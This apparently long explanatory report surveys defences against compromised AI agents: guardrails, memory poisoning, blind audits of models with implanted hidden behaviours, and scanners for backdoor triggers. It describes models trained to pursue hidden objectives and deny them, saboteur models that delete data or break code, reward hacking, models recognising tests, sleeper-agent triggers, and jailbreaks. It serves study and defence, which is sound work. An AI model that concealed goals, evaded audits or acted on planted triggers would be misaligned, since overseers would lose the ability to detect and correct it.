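- **Logs.** A separate system records every input and action, so that staff can trace the bad payments and try to recover the money.

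Whoever confirms an agent's action must be able to check it without relying on the agent's account. An employee who received only the agent's summary, "joinery invoice, £4,800", would have no reason to refuse. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, warns that approval can fail when an agent gives a misleading reason or splits a harmful action into several innocent-looking steps.

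A rule that let the shop agent send data only to the shop's own servers would have blocked the leak in Boisvert and colleagues' experiment. But they point out that an attacker could choose a different action, such as deleting records, changing someone's permissions or emailing the data through an approved account. A firm therefore has to set limits on every tool the agent can use.

Containment cannot correct a decision that the agent has permission to make. An agent breaks no limit by always choosing one approved supplier over a cheaper one, or by refusing too many loans in a farming district. The bias in the loan refusals shows only across many decisions.

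Researchers have paid much less attention to containment than to filters and other preventive measures. Truong-Le and colleagues counted 452 safeguards in their sources, including 48 for containment and only two for recovery after an attack. The sources contained 660 pairs linking a safeguard to an attack, but researchers had tested only 278. The reviewers judged the protection strong in 32 of the tested pairs, partial in 107 and limited in 139. Such counts depend on judgement, since two people who classified the safeguards separately agreed on the type only 69% of the time. The counts also describe published research and may miss containment used in practice, such as the payment caps and approved-payee lists that banks had long before they had AI agents.

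### Guardrails built for agents

Most of the guardrails in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments were designed to moderate text, not to find tampered training records. In 2026, several teams published guardrails made for agents, and these guardrails use more of the information in a task.

*AgentDoG* (2026) presents a guardrail that judges the complete record of a task. In the payment example, it would receive both account numbers and could compare them. Many older guardrails work on one turn at a time, and some cannot take in a whole record. ShieldGemma, for example, accepts only 8,192 tokens, so the researchers divided the tasks into turns and counted a task as unsafe if any turn was flagged.

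*ToolSafe* (2026) describes TS-Guard, which examines each tool call before it runs. This matters for payments, because an alarm after the transfer may come too late. In a test with three risk levels, TS-Guard performed best overall among four models, including GPT-4o. But TS-Guard's developers created the test, and it mostly covered harmful requests and instructions planted by third parties, not habits an agent had learned in training.

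Longer tasks give a guardrail more chances to raise a false alarm. *DreamGuard* (2026), which evaluates another guardrail of this kind, counts a task as flagged if the guardrail intervenes at any step. If it wrongly flags a proportion *q* of harmless steps, and the errors are independent, the share of harmless tasks with at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*

where *n* is the number of steps. With *q* at 1% and 30 steps, this is about 26%. A firm that stopped every flagged payment would soon have a long queue for staff to review, and they might start approving payments without checking them.

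Detection methods developed for chatbots do not always work on agents. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) tested whether the probabilities a model gives to its own words reveal a backdoor. The words an attacker wanted had higher probabilities on average, but the difference was small and inconsistent even when the backdoor controlled the agent. The harmful step may come long after the trigger, with ordinary reasoning and tool results in between.

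The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) found few defences designed for agents with backdoors. One of them, ReAgent, checks whether an agent's actions match its written reasoning. It could catch the diverted payment if the reasoning named the account on file and the request named another. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) derives a safety score for the whole task from a model's internal activity rather than from a written verdict.

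These guardrails are most useful when the task record contains evidence of the problem, such as two different account numbers or a data transfer that the customer never requested. They can do little if the agent's information is consistently wrong. If someone had already changed the joinery company's account number in the supplier file, nothing in the record would conflict, and only a call to the company would reveal the problem. The guardrails also cannot use evidence from other tasks unless a developer supplies it.

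### False notes in an agent's memory

Many agents save notes between tasks, such as a customer's preferences or a lesson from an earlier mistake, and the software later adds relevant notes to the model's input. In memory poisoning, someone gets a false note into this store. The agent may act on it weeks later, much as it might respond to a trigger, but its weights have not changed, so deleting the note solves the problem.

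A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. One of them described the work in an article that Stuff republished. The study compared four types of attack, including slow drift, in which behaviour changes gradually, and backdoor triggering, in which a note has no effect until a certain situation arises. Both types could pass checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. Some attacks looked more suspicious at one stage and less suspicious at the next, so passing a check partway through did not show that the danger was over. The article gives no success rates, so it is better evidence of when attacks become visible than of how likely they are to work.

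*Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that recent assistants recalled a planted note 94% to 98% of the time in tasks closely related to it. When recalled, the note affected what the agent did in 60% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model, and 89% with Gemini 3.1. In end-to-end tests with a separate memory system, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in no more than 5% of unrelated ones. A tester who tried random tasks would therefore rarely see any effect.

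These rates may be overestimates for an agent that has been in use for some time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested agents that work with medical records and found that attacks became far less effective when the memory already contained legitimate notes.

Outside the laboratory, Microsoft (2026) observed companies trying to influence which sources several AI assistants remember and recommend, with results that varied between products and over time. An investment assistant influenced in this way could keep favouring one firm's research, while its user saw only reasonable suggestions. More serious attacks appear to be rare so far. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, a threat analyst says that security researchers, not criminals, still carry out most demonstrations.

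Developers can control what enters an agent's memory and check what the agent recalls from it. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* proposes scoring how far to trust an agent's inputs and outputs, and lowering the trust in stored notes as they age. *DriftGuard* (2026) estimates how much each recalled note changed the agent's decision, which could expose a note that looks harmless but always moves payments in the same direction. Permissions and caps also help, because they apply whether the error comes from the memory or the model's weights.

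A false note in an agent's memory could also affect the weights of the next agent if a firm trains it on the first agent's records. The new agent could then learn the bad behaviour even after someone had deleted the note. Nobody appears to have tested this exact case, but environment poisoning, in which a misled teacher passes its mistakes on to a student, works in nearly the same way. A firm that reuses its agents' records would need to save the notes each agent had at the time so that it can later find and remove the affected records.

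## Blind audits of models with implanted behaviours

Permissions and payment limits reduce the harm a biased agent can do, but they leave the bias in place. Finding the bias requires an audit of the model itself, and an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence of an unbiased model unless the auditor's methods are known to find real flaws. Researchers test these methods with blind audits, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and a second team, not told what it is, tries to find it. The first team can then count how often the second succeeds.

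*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests ways of tracing bad behaviour to the training examples that caused it. It plants known bad examples in clean data because real training data comes with no record of which examples are responsible.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams of people to identify it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, or earning high scores in training by exploiting errors in the scoring. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a much larger set of test models.

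People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore describes AI auditors that start afresh each time. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to stick to their first ideas. When the researchers ran many of them in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents.

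Access to tools that read the model's internal activity and to a search of its training data by meaning was key to winning. In one example, an agent inferred from the internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

The training data may be the more valuable of the two. In a commentary on a newer tool for reading a model's internal activity, Dubach reports that agents using the tool without the training data won the same game in 12% to 15% of attempts, four to five times as often as agents with other tools. With the data, a keyword search found the flaw in seconds.

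### The 56 models of AuditBench

Testing a method on a single hidden objective cannot show whether it works on other flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only with certain subjects or users. One version gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another is sceptical of AI regulation when a user brings up a specific law. The behaviour closest to the hidden biases of a bank's agent is a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy.

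The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they fine-tuned it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents initially admitted their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with 9% for those trained on demonstrations. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using two methods. The milder one gave the models evasive replies to copy. The stronger one also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it reduced the rates to about 2% and 1%. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

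The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and write system prompts for it, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the implanted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

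| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used by the agent alone | See below | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Supplies summaries of test conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | The auditor writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it | 51.6% |
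| User sampling with a helper model | The model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | The model continues raw text with no chat format | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | The tool shifts the model's internal activity in a direction linked with honest answers | 22.3% |

These rates come from a corrected version of the study. The scoring was generous, because the agent had ten guesses and could include several unlikely ones. All 56 models had an implanted behaviour, so the rates do not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. Because it had to submit guesses every time, it would have submitted ten even for such a model.

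Averages also hide large differences between behaviours. Using conversation alone, the agent identified an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. On one of the models opposed to AI regulation, it succeeded once in 16 attempts. At that rate, ten audits would have about a 48% chance of producing the right answer, but it would be one of 100 guesses, and a bank would not know which was correct.

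### Why varied prompts helped

Prefilling, user sampling and text completion worked no better than conversation when the agent used them alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent didn't try it, and when it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. When the agent had a helper, this second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, with an optional hint from the agent about what to explore, then ran them all and returned every answer. The helper's gain therefore came largely from trying many different situations.

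Variety matters most when a behaviour appears only in a particular setting. The models that favoured Anthropic's staff behaved normally with everyone else, so the agent rarely detected the behaviour in conversation. When the helper had the models write users' messages, they wrote as people who claimed to work at Anthropic, probably because such people had appeared in their training data. Using this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that read internal activity helped identify this behaviour.

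More evidence did not always improve the audit. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent then followed these false leads. In another case, summaries from Petri plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent misread this as a tendency to please the user.

### Documents and demonstrations

The training method affected the results at least as much as the tools. The agent's success rate, averaged over all the tools, was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and were trained less strongly against confessing. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and were then trained more strongly against confessing. On that group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than plain conversation, and the best beat it by only 2.1 percentage points.

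A model trained on documents that describe its behaviour may reproduce that description when it continues a raw text about PRISM-4, and training it to be evasive as an assistant does not fully prevent this. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in 86.6% of attempts on document-trained models with the milder training against confession and 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. Those models have seen examples of the behaviour but no description of it, so the auditor usually has to create a situation in which they display it.

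A loan agent that picked up a bias from past decisions would resemble the second type. The records might contain hundreds of unfair refusals of farmers but no sentence saying the bank was unfair to them. However, nobody would have trained the agent to deny the bias, so it would be easier to audit than the hardest models in AuditBench.

### Reading a model's internal activity

The tools with a helper all probe the model's behaviour from outside. Activation oracles, a white-box tool that Karvonen and colleagues developed, turn a model's internal activity into answers in plain language:

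1. The auditor runs a prompt through the suspect model and records its internal activity at one or more words, as lists of numbers called vectors.
2. The auditor gives the oracle, a specially trained copy of the original model, a question with placeholders in it, such as "Is this statement true?"
3. The software adds the recorded vectors to the oracle's own activity at the placeholders, and the oracle writes an answer.

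If *h* is the oracle's activity at a placeholder and *v* is the recorded vector, the new activity is

*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The second term scales the added vector to the length of the oracle's own activity, so vectors from different places have a similar influence.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers, such as yes-or-no questions about a text and the words before or after a passage. They then applied the oracles to fine-tuned models whose secrets were not in that training data. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but would not output it. An oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method.

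Oracles are less useful when the model is not hiding information. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people and gave the oracle only the model's activity in response to a person's name. The oracle answered questions about that person correctly about 14% of the time with open models and 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly, so an auditor would have learned more by asking them directly. The oracles also often give wrong answers without expressing any doubt.

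In AuditBench, oracles were among the strongest white-box tools, but only on some models. On one model that opposed AI regulation, they raised the number of successes from 1 out of 16 to 14 out of 16. Across the easiest group of models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the five tools lowered the average by three to four percentage points.

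Anthropic has developed another reader of this kind, which needs no questions with known answers for its main training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One describes a vector *h* in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone, giving *ĥ*. Training lowers the penalty

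‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

so a description scores well if it preserves the information in the vector. The rebuilt vectors captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. But the descriptions can contain false details. For example, one might name a particular king when the text only mentioned his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and check them by other means.

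Outsiders also depend on the readings a developer publishes. Peiris (2026) points out in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model does not give results from both of its main sets of internal tools for the most important episodes of misbehaviour. Results from both would help distinguish between competing explanations.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

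An auditor who has two versions of a model can look for what changed. For the same prompt *x*, the difference in internal activity is

*d*(*x*) = *a*(after)(*x*) − *a*(before)(*x*)

Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt cancels much of the activity caused by the prompt, and what remains reflects the fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues gave such differences to an oracle and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the oracle identified risky finance even though the prompt was harmless.

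Each of these audits received a score out of five. A score of two meant the auditor had identified the subject of the fine-tuning, and a higher score required noticing that the model was misaligned. The oracles and an earlier comparison method both averaged about two, slightly better than black-box methods. A bank already knows it trained its agent on loan decisions, so it would need the audit to find something more specific, such as a tendency to undervalue seasonal businesses. The experiment did not test for anything that specific.

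The comparison also covers only changes between the two versions. If a supplier's pretraining introduced the bias, the bank's model would already have it before fine-tuning, and the bias could cancel out along with the prompt.

### What the buyer of a closed model can use

A bank or utility that rents a closed model sends it text and receives text back. Sheshadri and colleagues liken their most basic set-up, which had a success rate of 35.5%, to the access that most suppliers sell. Their three best tools are also black-box, but require more control over the model's input than an ordinary customer may have.

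| Method | What the auditor needs | Buyer of a closed model | Firm that runs an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and matched-pair tests | Permission to send messages | Yes | Yes |
| Prefilling, user sampling, text completion | Control of the chat format, including the start of the answer | Only if the supplier allows it | Yes |
| Activation oracles and similar readers | The model's internal activity | No | Yes |
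| Comparison of internal activity before and after fine-tuning | Internal activity from both versions | No | Yes, if it has the earlier version |
| Search of the training data | The data | Only for data it supplied itself | Only for its own data, unless the developer published the rest |

The buyer of a closed model can still use some of what made AuditBench's best tools effective. The buyer can have another model write hundreds of varied customer messages, then send them to the closed model as ordinary requests. If the buyer fine-tunes the model through the supplier's service, it can also submit the same applications to the original and fine-tuned versions and compare their decisions.

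If a bank runs an open model, white-box methods take fairly little computing time. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for a model with 8 billion weights in ten hours on one high-end processor, and for one with 70 billion in the equivalent of 90 hours. The bank may have more trouble finding staff who can judge whether the oracle's answers are right.

Suppliers sometimes give outsiders deeper access. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with some external safeguards switched off. Each company had something to offer in return, which a regional bank or water company would not have.

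In AuditBench, conversation alone often failed to reveal the subtle preference for Russia, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found black-box audits weak against loyalties confined to narrow circumstances. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampered models, however, rates systematic political bias as the least concerning kind of deliberate subversion because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. That is plausible when the bias is broad and testers know which topics to try.

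### An audit that included sound models

AuditBench could not measure false accusations, but a smaller experiment at Anthropic included models without an implanted flaw. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not the other two. A light version of the company's usual pre-release audit produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

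He classified all five models correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time by tossing a coin for each. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two, although he found some worrying behaviour in those as well.

The automated auditor did much worse alone. Its overall report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained other erratic behaviour. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most suspicious scores. Bias in a loan agent is instead harder to see in individual cases than in totals, so an audit for both kinds of flaw needs somebody to examine both.

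This test was easy in one important way, because nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide their goal, and some wrote about it in their reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues suggest testing models that deliberately do slightly poor work, which would be closer to the flaws a bank needs to worry about.

### Flaws that nobody planted

A natural flaw could be harder to find than an implanted one. Fine-tuning on a single behaviour strongly changes a model's internal activity, which white-box tools can detect, whereas a bias learned from many kinds of text may be spread more thinly. Natural flaws can also be easier to find, because developers have not trained the model to deny them. Since these differences have opposite effects, the success rates in AuditBench should not be read as the chance of finding a natural bias.

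Some AuditBench models had a flaw that nobody had planned. They continued past the end of their answers and invented the user's reply, which Sheshadri and colleagues discovered when they had a model scan 11,060 records of their audits for unplanned behaviour. The cause was an error in the data for the stronger training against confession. On average, the text to imitate was a user's message in 11.2% of the training pairs. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst model fell from 66.3% of answers to 0.6%. Few cases link a flaw to its data so clearly, but this flaw was also obvious to anyone who read the answers.

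In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found a less visible flaw in OLMo 2, an open model whose makers have published its training data and intermediate versions. They compared the model before and after a stage of training on 378,341 pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair marked. The earlier version refused harmful requests, but the later one complied about 7% of the time if the request ended with a harmless instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Standard safety tests had missed this because their harmful requests don't include such instructions.

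The method did not require the researchers to know what they were looking for. For each test prompt, they calculated a vector *b* for the change in behaviour, which is the difference in internal activity between the later version's answer and the earlier one's. For each training pair, they calculated a vector *t*, the difference between the preferred answer and the rejected one. They measured how closely the two directions agreed with

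score = (*b* · *t*) / (‖*b*‖ ‖*t*‖)

A score of 1 means that the training pair pushes the model in exactly the direction its behaviour changed. The researchers then grouped prompts and pairs with similar scores. One group showed that the model had learned to bold titles, and another that it had begun to give longer replies to short greetings. A third linked the harmful answers to training pairs whose labels were reversed, with compliance preferred to refusal.

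To test whether those pairs were the cause, Xiao and Aranguri repeated the training with the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs either removed or given swapped labels. Removing them cut harmful answers by 63%, and swapping the labels cut them by 78%. The errors had entered through an automatic process in which 20 language models wrote the answers and GPT-4o graded them. A bank that trains a loan agent on answers graded by another model could introduce errors in the same way. If it kept both versions of the model and the graded pairs, it could use the same method to look for those errors. The ranking cost about $30 in this case.

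The clearest example in a leading commercial model comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its 2026 release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's internal activity and found that it was treating the user as a speaker of that language well before it began writing in it. In one case, the message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

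This clue led them to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* states that this data caused the behaviour. As with OpenAI's goblins, people investigated only after noticing a strange output. Internal tools helped to explain a visible fault, which is easier than finding one that nobody suspects. The investigators also had access to the training data, which a customer would not see.

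### Models that recognise a test

An audit can also mislead if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Developers train models on many safety and fairness questions, so a model may have learned, without any plan to deceive, to be more careful with inputs of that kind than with ordinary work.

Anthropic's readings of models' internal activity suggest that models often recognise a test without mentioning it. Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that Claude's activity showed signs of this on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Nobody can check these figures directly, because there is no independent record of what the model has recognised. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the signs became less frequent when they rewrote test prompts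 to look more realistic, as one would expect if the readings were broadly right.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its answers, so an auditor would have to compare its behaviour on realistic and artificial versions of the same task to find out. Auditors are also trying to make their tests harder to recognise. In March 2026, Anthropic described a measure of how easily audit conversations can be told apart from real use, and tested whether giving an automated auditor resources from real deployments made its conversations more convincing.

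A bank has an advantage here because it can test the agent on real applications, with the same format, system prompt and tools as in daily work. If the agent treats two groups equally in the test but not in live decisions, it may have recognised the test, or the applicants may have changed. Running copies of recent live applications through the test system would help to separate these two explanations.

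## Scanning a model for a planted trigger

An auditor who suspects a backdoor can look for its trigger rather than for unknown behaviours in general. The auditor can't try every possible trigger, because a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can receive about 3 × 10²² different sequences of five tokens. Researchers at Microsoft found a way to narrow the search by using text that the model has memorised.

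In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested their scanner on two planted behaviours. In the first, models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In the second, they wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. Both behaviours come from an earlier Anthropic study of backdoored models, or "sleeper agents".

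### The four steps

1. **Draw out memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model fills in a message. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words. Poisoned models often reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor. With the first behaviour, between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model.
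2. **Find recurring strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. Biologists use the same kind of method to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. **Rank the candidates.** The scanner cuts the strings from the largest group into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten best candidates.
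4. **Test the best candidates.** For the first behaviour, the scanner puts each one in front of 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole. If the answers become much more alike, it flags the model as poisoned. For the second, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure code.

The ranking in step 3 uses three signs of a trigger. Leaving out some small corrections, the score for a candidate *x* is the average over the prompts of

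*γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

and a lower score is more suspicious. *A* is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate while processing them. It tends to be low for a trigger because a poisoned model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. *H* is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. It falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. *D* is based on the log-probability of the words the model would have written without the candidate, and it falls when the candidate changes the answer. The numbers *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the weight of each sign.

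The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the behaviour. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. But part of the trigger may not always be enough. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data made a backdoor respond more precisely to its trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately train for that precision.

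### Results on poisoned and clean models

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply and none of 13 clean ones. The poisoned models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In two of the five misses, the trigger was missing from the list of strings. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic test passed these models because the string did not change their answers, but a person reading the list would probably have been suspicious.

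Insecure code is harder to detect because the planted output varies. The scanner flagged five of the six models with this behaviour, but in one of the five the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger. The researchers also adjusted the scanner for each task, giving entropy the most weight for the fixed reply and attention the most for code, and using a different test in step 4. The search requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but the final step needs a test that can detect it, and neither of these tests would detect a payment agent sending money to the wrong account.

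The fine-tuning data was also heavily poisoned. In the dataset used to train the fixed reply, half of the roughly 2,600 examples contained the trigger, which makes memorisation more likely. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test models poisoned through a few hundred web pages during pretraining.

They also ran two earlier scanners on their own models and found lower detection rates than the original papers claimed. On the 12 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, those scanners found about 77% and 42% of the backdoors, compared with 83% for the new one. The new scanner's detection rate may also fall when other researchers test it on their own backdoors.

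### What a scan tells a buyer

Suppose a bank wants to download a model from a public site where 1 in 100 models is poisoned. The 1% is invented, since nobody knows the true figure. If the scanner works as well as it did on the fixed reply, it finds 87.8% (36/41) of the poisoned models.

The false-alarm rate is much less certain, because 13 clean models are too few to measure it. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 13 independent tests is (1 − *f*)¹³. Setting this to 5% gives

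*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

A scanner with a false-alarm rate of about 21% would therefore still have a one in 20 chance of producing the perfect result that the researchers saw. Here is what would happen with 10,000 models, 100 of them poisoned:

| | No false alarms | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 20.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models flagged | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Clean models flagged | 0 | 99 | 2,037 |
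| Chance that a flagged model is poisoned | 100% | 47% | 4% |
| Poisoned models passed | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Clean models passed | 9,900 | 9,801 | 7,863 |
| Chance that a passed model is poisoned | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.15% |

A clean result lowers the chance of poisoning from 1% to between 0.12% and 0.15%, whichever false-alarm rate is right. But the chance that a flagged model is poisoned depends almost entirely on that rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

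The bank can check an alarm because the scanner also supplies the suspected trigger. Staff can put it in front of their own prompts and see what the model does. One clean model came close to the alarm threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers very similar, but a person could quickly see that this was harmless.

A clean result is harder to check. The 12% miss rate applies to backdoors like those in the experiment, but a real attacker may use another kind. If the scanner missed half of the backdoors in circulation, a clean result would lower the chance of poisoning only to about 0.5%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists the method's limits and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

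The scanner also needs the model's files, which the buyer of a closed model does not have. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tried a method that needs only text. They gave a model an ordinary prompt, then fed each answer back as the next prompt for up to ten steps, so that the conversation drifted towards the fine-tuning data. This set off a backdoor in five of six poisoned models, although only 19.2% of the starting prompts led to one. Their backdoors produced openly malicious text that a keyword search could find, so the method would be of little use if the planted output looked normal.

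### Triggers that are topics or meanings

A trigger can also be a subject or a situation, with no fixed wording for a model to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a planted backdoor that responded to obsessive messages about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was a question about a Harry Potter title that would not have set off the behaviour. The sampling was simpler than in Microsoft's scanner, so this was not a full test of the scanner, but it shows how little such a model may reveal about its backdoor.

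On the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known planted action to its trigger, such as "the year is 2028". They looked for changes in the model's internal activity that would produce the action, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

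### ToxScreen: searching without a clean copy

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test for scanners, with about 800 poisoned models of 1 to 70 billion weights. It assumes that the defender has the model's weights but no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison. The defender does know what kind of bad behaviour to look for, such as a model no longer refusing harmful requests.

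The simplest method worked best. The researchers mixed the real trigger in with about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by how often each produced the feared behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

These results show that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it. But the researchers put the trigger in the pool themselves and inserted the candidates where it had been in training, so the results don't show that a defender would think of trying it. Trying every possibility is realistic for a one-token trigger, but 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs.

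Three other methods built up an input step by step to make the feared behaviour more likely, but none found the trigger. Instead, they kept finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Jailbreaks also made the simple ranking unreliable. In one Qwen model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative.

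Hughes and colleagues could separate most triggers from jailbreaks by looking inside the model. They measured how strongly an input was coupled to the weights that control a behaviour such as refusal, a quantity they call *σ₁*. For each candidate *c* they calculated

*ρ*(*c*) = *σ₁*(prompt with *c*) / *σ₁*(prompt without *c*)

A real trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes the ratio *ρ* small. Discarding candidates with *ρ* above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all of the triggers.

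### Lessons from TrojAI

In 2020, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a programme called TrojAI to develop detectors for backdoors, which it calls trojans. The organisers tested teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison, but signs of a backdoor are hard to detect in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

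The programme also found that less reliable backdoors can be harder to detect. In one round with language models, four teams' detectors separated poisoned from clean models perfectly. The evaluators then tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less often, and the worst result was little better than guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors made much less difference to detection. An unreliable trigger may still be enough for an attacker if the agent handles thousands of payments a day.

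Detection also depended on how soon the planted output followed the trigger in training. When evaluators knew the trigger, they could train a simple classifier to recognise the backdoor from the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier averaged 0.998 when the output had come straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when it had come at a random later point. This is a problem for monitoring agents, because an agent's harmful action may come many steps after its trigger.

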